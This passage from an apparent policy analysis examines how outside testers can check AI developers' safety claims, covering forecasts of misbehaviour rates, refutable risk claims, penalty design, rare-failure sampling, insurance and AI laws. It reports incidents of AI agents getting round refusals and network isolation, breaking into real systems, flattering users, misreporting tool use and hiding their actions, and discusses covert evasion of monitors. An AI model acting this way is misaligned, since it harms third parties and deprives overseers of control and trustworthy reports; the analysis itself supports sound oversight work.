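| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
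| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. An error that large matters a great deal for a safety claim, but a Brier score would hardly penalize it, because the two rates differ by only about 0.03 percentage points and the expected loss from the error is the square of that difference, about 0.0000001.

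The forecast was within a factor of two of the observed rate for 15 of the 20 kinds and too low for the other five. Repeating the previous model's rates would have been within a factor of two for 13. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this simple method, and the results did not support it. Simulation was closer than the simple method for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

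Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering may improve the forecasts considerably.

Some features of the trial weaken its evidence. The researchers revised their forecasts after the release, but before they looked at the outcomes. They also left out business customers, coding tools and conversations with attached files. The rates depend on what the grading model classifies as misbehaviour. The forecasts also give little information about very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

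### Behaviour that surprised the developer

A forecast can cover only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated test results had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw the update on Monday.

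OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. If so, even a company that understood every change might not have foreseen the result.

In other cases, the company already had the evidence and hadn't looked at it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations.

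The earliest of these incidents took place in April 2026. Anthropic found them in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Six of the runs had led to a break-in. Anthropic blames the faulty set-up more than the models' aims, because the models mostly thought the real systems were part of the exercise. However, in all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on.

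OpenAI had a similar delay with an agent that it had asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was refused access at a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and found a way round the refusal. It retrieved non-public files on 18 June 2026, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI learned of this only in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It found out through a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

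A developer can be wrong even about whether its safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on part of Anthropic's traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through this route. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and afterwards changed one of its risk ratings for the worse.

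These cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often developers are surprised. They do show that a developer may lack the knowledge that the informed expert has in the models. In the models, both parties also see the data when they arrive, whereas here the developer had the data first, did not know what they contained, and later decided when to tell others. OpenAI says, in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that the field has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour seen in training and testing.

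### Whether published claims can be refuted

A developer that doesn't know the exact risks could still make a claim precise enough to fail. Many published claims are not that precise. The table takes five statements from 2026 and asks which observation would contradict each:

| Statement | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 poses "very low alignment risk" (Anthropic, June) | None specified; even a serious incident is possible when the risk is very low |
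| Claude Sonnet 5 is less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation (Anthropic, June) | One such evaluation on which Sonnet 5 scores higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 does not cross the weapons threshold (Anthropic, May) | A trial in which it replaces a world-leading specialist, if both sides first agree how to judge this |
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Anthropic, August) | Monitors often miss models that testers have told to evade them, if Anthropic says beforehand how often is too often |
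| OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra reaches the critical cyber level (OpenAI, August) | Proof that OpenAI already had enough evidence to rule it out |

Only the comparison between Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 is a universal claim, like "all swans are white". Anthropic uses it to conclude that Sonnet 5 does not cross a separate threshold, for automating AI research. If Sonnet 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on even one evaluation, the claim would be false, but the conclusion might still be true.

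The risk ratings are the hardest claims to test. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low" too, but higher than for earlier models. The label covers a range of risks, and nobody outside the company knows how wide that range is. In the April assessment, Anthropic also reported that it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. Anthropic judged that this did not imply a significantly higher risk of serious harm. That judgement may be correct, but to make it refutable, Anthropic would have had to state in advance how much of this behaviour was too much.

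Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats the rating "very low alignment risk" for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. On the same day, Anthropic's staff identified the three break-ins. These involved other models, and in any case no reader could tell whether they contradicted such a rating. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and it could do so without conceding that the earlier rating was false.

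*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside analysis of the August report, breaks the overall rating down into several products of three terms, most of which are also rated in words. Multiplying these ratings compounds their vagueness. Three "low" terms give a risk of one in 1,000 if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in 100.

The same analysis calls the claim about covert capabilities the most important one in the report. Anthropic uses this term for the ability to undermine oversight on purpose, and several of its other claims rely on the assumption that monitoring would have revealed such behaviour. A clean monitoring record can't support that assumption, because a model with strong covert capabilities would also produce one. Testers would need to instruct models to hide their actions, then count how often the monitors catch them.

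*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic reworded the threshold for the weapons claim in that model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the critique argues that it raises the threshold, so a model that stays below the new one may have reached the old one. A developer that can redefine the threshold between one AI model and the next has more freedom than the expert in the economic models, who can't revise a claim after announcing it.

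OpenAI's statement about Astra, reported by Reuters in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), is about what the company knows. It would be true whether or not Astra had the capability, as long as OpenAI couldn't tell. Such an admission can still be useful because it gives a reason to take precautions before the answer is known. OpenAI classified Astra at the critical level on 1 September.

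A company could fairly defend verbal ratings for catastrophes, because nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, and an invented number would look more reliable than it is. A developer can still make a refutable claim about ordinary misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003 per cent or more. They would not have upheld this claim if their audit had found ten examples of a new kind in about 700,000 sampled conversations. It found no new kind. The result assumes that the audit finds every kind with at least ten examples, and OpenAI carried out the audit itself, but an outside tester could adopt the same rule.

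### What penalties do when nobody is informed

If no developer knows the probabilities, the late-incident contract will deter those that admit it and attract those that are wrongly sure of themselves.

Suppose a tester pays a developer 1 for claiming that a failure rate is no more than twice the developer's forecast, and charges it 10 if the real rate is higher. Two developers make forecasts as accurate as those for GPT-5.4, where five of the 20 real rates were more than twice the forecast. The first developer knows this record and puts its chance of being wrong at 25 per cent, so it expects to lose 1.5 (1 − 0.25 × 10) and declines to make the claim. The second trusts its forecast and puts the chance at 2 per cent, so it expects to gain 0.8 (1 − 0.02 × 10) and makes the claim.

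The tester then receives a claim only from the overconfident developer, which has a one in four chance of being false. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 40, the overconfident developer still expects to gain 0.2, while any developer that thinks its claim has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being false won't make it.

The cautious developer has another option if the contract lets it choose the limit. It can leave a larger margin above its forecast:

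| Claimed limit | GPT-5.4 rates above the limit | Expected payoff with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the forecast | 5 of 20 | −1.5 |
| Three times the forecast | 3 of 20 | −0.5 |
| Five times the forecast | 1 of 20 | +0.5 |

Twenty rates from one model are too few to set real margins, but they illustrate how the choice of margin works. With a margin of five, the cautious developer can sign and expect a gain. But its claim will look worse than its rival's because it names a higher limit, even if the two systems are equally safe. If customers or regulators favour the developer that names the lower limit, they reward overconfidence, and the penalty has to be large enough that the overconfident developer itself expects it to outweigh that reward.

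Penalties may also teach developers how accurate their forecasts are. The second developer loses 1.5 per claim on average, so after enough claims it should either notice that its forecasts are worse than it thought or run out of money. This works only if failures are common enough to count, because a developer that is wrong about a very rare failure could collect payments for years before anything contradicted it.

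### Investigation in place of knowledge

Under Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, the developer doesn't have to be informed from the start, because anyone who can investigate before making a claim can become informed enough to sign. A simulated release is one such investigation. The audit in Williams and colleagues' method would have revealed calculator hacking to the developer before GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, went on sale. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common.

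The break-ins at Anthropic support the same reply. Once the company started looking, it identified all three by the next day. A penalty for undiscovered incidents would have given it a reason to look in April.

If a developer pays a penalty only for incidents that come to light, it has a reason not to check its own records. A tester could avoid this by charging the developer less for incidents it finds and reports promptly than for incidents that others discover.

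Investigation has limits too. The forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that the audit that would have revealed calculator hacking did not make its frequency predictable. An overconfident developer may also see no point in paying for an investigation because it thinks it already knows the answer. The tester can respond by refusing claims made without an investigation.

A tester without access to a developer's private records can still do some forecasting herself. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts of model misbehaviour with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Using the public data, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in about 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The advantage is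 modest and was tested only on OpenAI's models, but it means the tester doesn't have to rely entirely on the developer's word.

She could also ask each developer for its earlier forecasts and the observed rates. From such a list for GPT-5.4, she would have learned to expect about a quarter of forecasts to be off by more than a factor of two, mostly in the dangerous direction. She could then require a margin based on that record instead of on the developer's confidence.

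## Can the evidence and the penalties be large enough?

A margin based on past forecasts works for failures that are common enough to count. Claims about rare failures need far more evidence, and a penalty that matches the harm may be more than the developer can pay. In the models, the tester can collect data forever and set any penalty. A real tester has a limited budget, and no test of fixed length can expose a bluffer who is free to announce any theory. A finite test can work if the developer has to claim a single failure rate, but a lower rate takes a longer test to check.

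### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims a failure rate below *p*. The tester wants 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a rate of exactly *p* would pass her test at most 5 per cent of the time. If she accepts only a clean record, she can work out the number of tests, *n*, as follows:

1. A system with a rate of *p* gets through *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
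2. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).
3. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*.

The deadlines in the late-incident contract come from the same equation. If the tester is willing to accept a few failures, she needs a longer test:

| Claimed limit | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
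|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

She has to choose a column in advance. If she plans 29,956 tests, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, a system exactly at the limit has two chances to pass and will pass almost 8 per cent of the time.

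Requiring zero failures is hard on honest developers. A system ten times safer than its developer claims still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 29,956 tests. A system would have to be about 58 times safer than claimed to pass 95 per cent of the time. If the tester instead runs 47,400 tests and allows one failure, the system that is ten times safer passes about 92 per cent of the time.

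After a failure, the developer may want to repair the system and continue the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the tester shouldn't just add the new results to the old ones. A repair can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removed, and the tester can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on many prompts at once, so the safest course is to start the count again.

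The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester asks each of 300 questions in 100 different ways, the 30,000 results are not all independent.

### The precedent of aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common target for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, excluding software faults. Littlewood and Strigini considered that exclusion unreasonable.

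If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without a failure, she should give even odds that it will run for at least as long again without one. To have even odds of another billion hours without a failure, she must watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. If she wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, she essentially has to believe before she starts that the program will run for a million hours without failing.

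A developer's record of safe products is only limited evidence that its next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies to a tester who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times in a row. The tester should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe products, that leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next one will be unsafe. This estimate is optimistic if the new product differs from the old ones, as a new AI model usually does.

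Repeated testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system, almost 12 times as much running time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. The international standard IEC 61508 also reflects this difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

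AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model cheaply. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that pace, the service handles 3 million messages in less than two minutes. But the same volume means the failure rate has to be lower, since a rate of one in a million would produce 2,500 failures a day. To support a claim of less than one failure a day, a tester would need about 7.5 billion test results without a failure, equal to three days of all ChatGPT traffic.

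Someone also has to judge the answers. Butler and Finelli point out that checking a program's output often takes longer than producing it. If a person needs a minute per answer, checking 3 million answers takes 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster but misses some failures. If it catches 80 per cent of them, the tester needs 3.75 million clean results instead of 3 million.

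### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Researchers have tried to get more information out of each test. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the answer the tester happens to see is harmless. They then estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be:

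1. They take a small set of prompts and measure this probability for each.
2. They select the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. They put the probabilities on a special logarithmic scale, on which the extreme values should rise along a straight line as the number of prompts grows.
4. They fit the line to the ten prompts and extend it to the larger set.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The other 28 per cent must therefore have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average.

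The direction of the error also matters for a safety claim. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast risks for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, and drew both sets from the same source. They did not study what happens when users start asking different questions.

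Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking one answer per prompt can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

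To avoid drawing so many samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered model gives it once in ten. The answer is 1,000 times as common in the altered model, so the tester counts each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 samples she would see it about 50 times, count 0.05 failures and estimate a rate of 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

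But the result applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the model Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving a harmful answer from 0.02 per cent to 45 per cent. A tester therefore needs a good sample of prompts as well as a good estimate of the risk for each.

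Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) later studied much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjusted the model's weights to make the event more common, and tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events below one in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 95 per cent of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. If that accuracy carried over, a tester checking a limit of one in 100 million would want an estimate below about one in 1.6 billion.

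Nobody knows whether it carries over. The researchers chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, which is rarely possible for serious harm. Importance sampling can also miss a type of failure that the altered model seldom produces, which makes the estimate too low with no visible sign of error.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. While it writes, they copy half-finished answers that look likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. They give each copy less weight, so the estimate is correct on average. The tester can also reuse the same samples if she and the developer later disagree about what counts as harmful.

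The choice of method also depends on which errors the tester most wants to avoid. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on small models and found that some often estimated the probability of a rare event at exactly zero. One method that tended to overestimate did worse when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but better when underestimates counted for much more. A developer allowed to choose the method has a reason to prefer one that underestimates, so the tester should specify the method in the contract.

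Most of these methods use a model's weights, its internal activity or the exact probabilities of its words, so an outside tester needs the developer's cooperation to use them. Jones and colleagues also tried a much more expensive version of their forecasts that needs only the model's written answers. They drew at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted how many contained a telltale keyword.

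### When the developer can't pay

Legal scholars call a party "judgment proof" if it can't fully pay for the harm it is liable for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has assets of $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million.

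A precaution that costs $50 million and removes the risk is worth taking for society but not for the developer. The developer also has an incentive to release the system when society would be better off without it. If release brings a profit of $40 million, the developer expects to gain $30 million, while society as a whole expects to lose $60 million. Shavell (2005) explains that parties that can't pay for all the harm they cause take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often. A higher penalty doesn't help, because a fine of $1 trillion costs this developer no more than one of $10 billion. A company can make the problem worse by moving a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

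When the penalty is limited, the quality of the evidence matters more. Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is one in 100,000, and the tester penalises the developer if any of 10,000 tests fails. She catches the false claim only 9.5 per cent of the time. Even if she takes all $10 billion after a failure, the developer expects to lose about $950 million and will still make the false claim if it brings in more than that. An honest developer, whose rate is one in a million, has a 1 per cent chance of a failure and expects to lose about $100 million.

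Now suppose she runs a million tests and imposes a penalty of $1 billion for five or more failures. She catches the false claim 97 per cent of the time, so the dishonest developer still expects to lose about $970 million. The honest one expects to lose less than $4 million. More evidence can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, but only for failures common enough to appear in a test.

### When the penalty comes late

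A penalty in the distant future also has less effect than one today. If a developer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a fine of $1 billion in ten years is equivalent to one of $386 million now. If there is also a 5 per cent chance each year that the company will go out of business, the figure falls to about $230 million. The managers who made the claim may also have left by then.

Discounting weakens the late-incident contract, because its proof assumes that the expert cares as much about a distant penalty as about an immediate one. Suppose the payment is 0.1, the penalty is 1 and each period is a day. A developer that knows nothing can claim an incident rate of one in 3,000 per day, which gives a deadline of 8,986 days, or almost 25 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a penalty that far away is worth less than the 0.1 payment, so the developer gains even in the worst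 case.

The tester could let the penalty grow by 10 per cent a year to cancel the discount. But after 25 years it would be more than ten times as large, and the developer might not be able to pay it.

### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond deals with both problems because the developer deposits the full penalty in advance and gets it back only if its claim survives. However, Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that requiring parties to have enough assets can shut out those with little money, even if their activity is worthwhile. Few AI companies could deposit $100 billion. If the money could earn six percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit would cost $6 billion a year to guard against an expected harm of $100 million.

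The tester must also decide when to return the bond, since the developer loses nothing if an incident happens after that. She had the same problem when she tried to turn the late-incident contract into a reward.

Compulsory insurance avoids the large deposit. An insurer covers the $100 billion and charges a yearly premium, so the developer pays now for the risk of a distant accident. In the example, a fair premium would be about $100 million. If the insurer can see that the developer has taken the $50 million precaution, it can cut the premium to almost nothing, so taking the precaution saves the developer money.

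If the insurer can't see the precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the developer saves $50 million by skipping it. The developer may even have less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, since the insurer now pays for the accident. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than a minimum asset requirement. This is a serious objection for AI, because even developers have trouble predicting how their models will behave.

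*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI liability insurance could develop as cyber insurance did, from broad, expensive policies to ones that reward specific security measures. But insurers need to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and they have no such record for rare AI catastrophes.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurance would make developers of the most advanced AI safer. It reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related losses seen so far, but treats catastrophes as a separate problem. For a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, its author favours making only the developer liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but gives the developer no financial reason to prevent harm above it.

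### Near misses and incident reports

The tester could also penalise near misses, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment without doing damage. Near misses are more common than disasters, so she needs fewer tests to measure their rate and can impose smaller penalties. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss and a 0.1 per cent chance of a $100 billion accident, a fine of $1 billion per near miss gives an expected cost of $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the accident. A developer with $10 billion can pay the fine.

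The weakness of this idea is that nobody knows how closely near misses and disasters are connected. A developer could train its system to avoid the behaviour that triggers the fine without making a disaster any less likely. Near misses would then become rarer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the system was safer.

She also has to find out about near misses, and the developer usually holds the records. A duty to report incidents would give her and the insurers the data they lack, but a developer that expects a fine has a reason to hide them. Suppose a hidden near miss has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. If the fine for a reported one is $1 billion, the fine for a hidden one has to exceed $10 billion to make reporting worthwhile, and this developer can't pay that much. The tester can lower the fine for reported incidents, which weakens the incentive to prevent them, or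 inspect the records often enough that the expected fine for hiding one is larger than the fine for reporting it. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, a fine of just over $2 billion for hidden incidents would be enough.

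## What can today's external testers reward or penalise?

The Illinois law of July 2026, the first in the United States to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, caps penalties at $3 million per violation. No American state can impose a fine close to $2 billion for hiding a near miss. Most external testing still takes place under voluntary agreements, and the developer decides what happens after a bad result.

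The table lists these laws and agreements as contracts in the economists' sense. This is an interpretation, since nobody drafted them as such, and their drafters might disagree with the classification. "Verification" means that a developer mainly stands to gain from the test results, and "refutation" means that it mainly stands to lose.

| Arrangement | Who pays the tester | What a developer gains by passing | What it loses if the claim later fails | Closest contract |
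|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests arranged by developers | The developer, unless the tester declines | Support for a release | Nothing fixed in advance | Verification |
| Proposed "frontier AI audits" | Mostly the developer, for now | Trust, and access to some government contracts | The audit finding lapses | Verification |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the law | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, if the claim was also unreasonable or in bad faith | Refutation |
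| New York's RAISE Act | No audit required | Nothing | Fines on the same scale | Refutation |
| California SB 813 | The developer | Evidence to use in court | Nothing under this law | Verification |
| California AB 1405 | The developer | Nothing | Nothing, but a careless auditor can lose its registration | Refutation, for the auditor |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, if it orders the test | Undisturbed sales | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if the developer broke a rule | Refutation |
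| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Probably the developer | Public credit | Reputation | Neither |

### Tests that developers arrange

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company has worked with outside testers since GPT-4. Some run their own tests before a release, some review OpenAI's methods, and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their own work. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in cash or free use of its models, and some decline. The company says no payment depends on the results.

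A good result gives OpenAI evidence to cite when it releases a model. A bad result may lead it to delay the release or add safeguards, but the company describes no result that would require it to do either. The arrangement therefore resembles a verification contract without a pass mark. In the licence models, the false-pass rate must not exceed the fee divided by the value of passing, but nobody can check that condition here until a pass is defined.

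OpenAI also reviews and approves what testers publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. Its sample contract terms make the results of tests on unreleased models confidential. So a tester that finds a serious problem before release can't warn the public without OpenAI's written permission.

Even if every tester is honest, a developer that allowed only favourable reports to appear could benefit from one tester's mistake, much as a company can benefit from publishing only its best leaderboard score. OpenAI doesn't claim a right to block reports for being unfavourable, and it points to reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published after its review. But outsiders can't see which reports went unpublished.

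Other developers follow similar practices. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three uses for outside testers: confirming the developer's own work, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying skills or staff it lacks. Only the first two uses can refute a claim. The forum says that outside tests can complement internal ones but don't replace them, and that developers choose when to involve testers and how deeply.

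A tester asked to confirm a developer's results may repeat the tests or only review their design. Repeating them can expose errors in how the developer ran them, which a design review can't. OpenAI chose a review for its experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download. The experiments measured how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, and few outsiders had the equipment to repeat them. OpenAI changed its procedure in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. An error in running the experiments could still have produced a false result that the review missed.

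The forum reports that testers usually repeat only the tests whose results raise concerns, such as a score just below a danger threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, since a small error in such a score could reverse the conclusion. But it doesn't help detect a developer's reported score that is far below the threshold and badly wrong.

### How much testers see, and for how long

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines published test reports and other public information about testers' access. External testers often get only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read answers but not inspect the model's internal workings. The time they get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with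 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The time limit restricts which claims a tester can check. Suppose each test is a simulated task that takes an hour, and she can run 100 at once, day and night. In five days she completes 12,000 tasks. If there were no failures, the results would support a claimed failure rate below about one in 4,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Four weeks would give her 67,200 tasks and support a claimed rate below about one in 22,000. These figures assume that her tests work from the first hour, but Charnock and colleagues point out that testers need time to design, debug and repeat them.

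They propose three levels of access, from black-box access with little information to full access to the model's internals with comprehensive information. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and full access might suit a model whose release depends on the results. Wider access can expose trade secrets and take up staff time, but they think safeguards from other industries could probably deal with both problems.

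*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, in which auditors would check a company's safety claims with access to confidential records and staff as well as models. It describes four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the first. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. Today's testers therefore still have to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

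Brundage and colleagues' proposal would also give audit findings something like a refutation condition. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true, for example after a change to the model. The developer would then lose the benefit of the finding but would not be penalised. To encourage companies to take part, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain work if governments adopted this requirement.

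### Fines for misleading statements

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) comes closer to a refutation contract. It prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. The act's fines apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

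A false claim alone isn't enough for a fine, because the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects an honest developer from punishment for bad luck, as a low type I error rate does in the economic models. The statistical tests in those models only compare the claim with the data. Under this exemption, the state's attorney general can also ask what the developer knew when it made the claim and whether it had looked at its own records.

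That could help with the overconfident developer, which the late-incident contract fails to deter. If the developer ignored a record of inaccurate forecasts, a court might find its belief in the claim unreasonable. But the claim must be definite enough to be false, and ratings such as "very low risk" are hardly that definite.

From 2028, developers must also publish a safety framework, and they can be fined for breaking it. But they write the framework themselves, and a cautious lawyer may advise them to promise less. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

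Starting in 2028, each large developer will have to hire an auditor every year. The developer pays, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. On a plain reading, these include the ban on misleading statements, since it appears in the same section of the law. But the auditor doesn't have to test the model, and the developer can release it without the auditor's approval.

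The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a misleading claim brought in $50 million, the attorney general would have to prove 18 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, before the penalties exceeded the gain.

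Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law. Victims can still sue under other laws, and a large damages award could hurt a developer far more than the fine. The limits of liability for catastrophic harm still apply to such awards.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to Illinois's law but doesn't require audits, and neither does California's earlier SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois copied New York's scale of fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois and New York laws both rule out private lawsuits.

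The European Union can impose larger fines. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also appoint its own experts, who don't depend on the developer for their fees, to test a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses them access.

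A failed safety claim doesn't automatically lead to a fine in Europe either. The Commission has to show that the provider broke a rule or gave misleading information, intentionally or through negligence, so a developer whose careful forecast turned out to be wrong might not be fined.

### Audits that help in court

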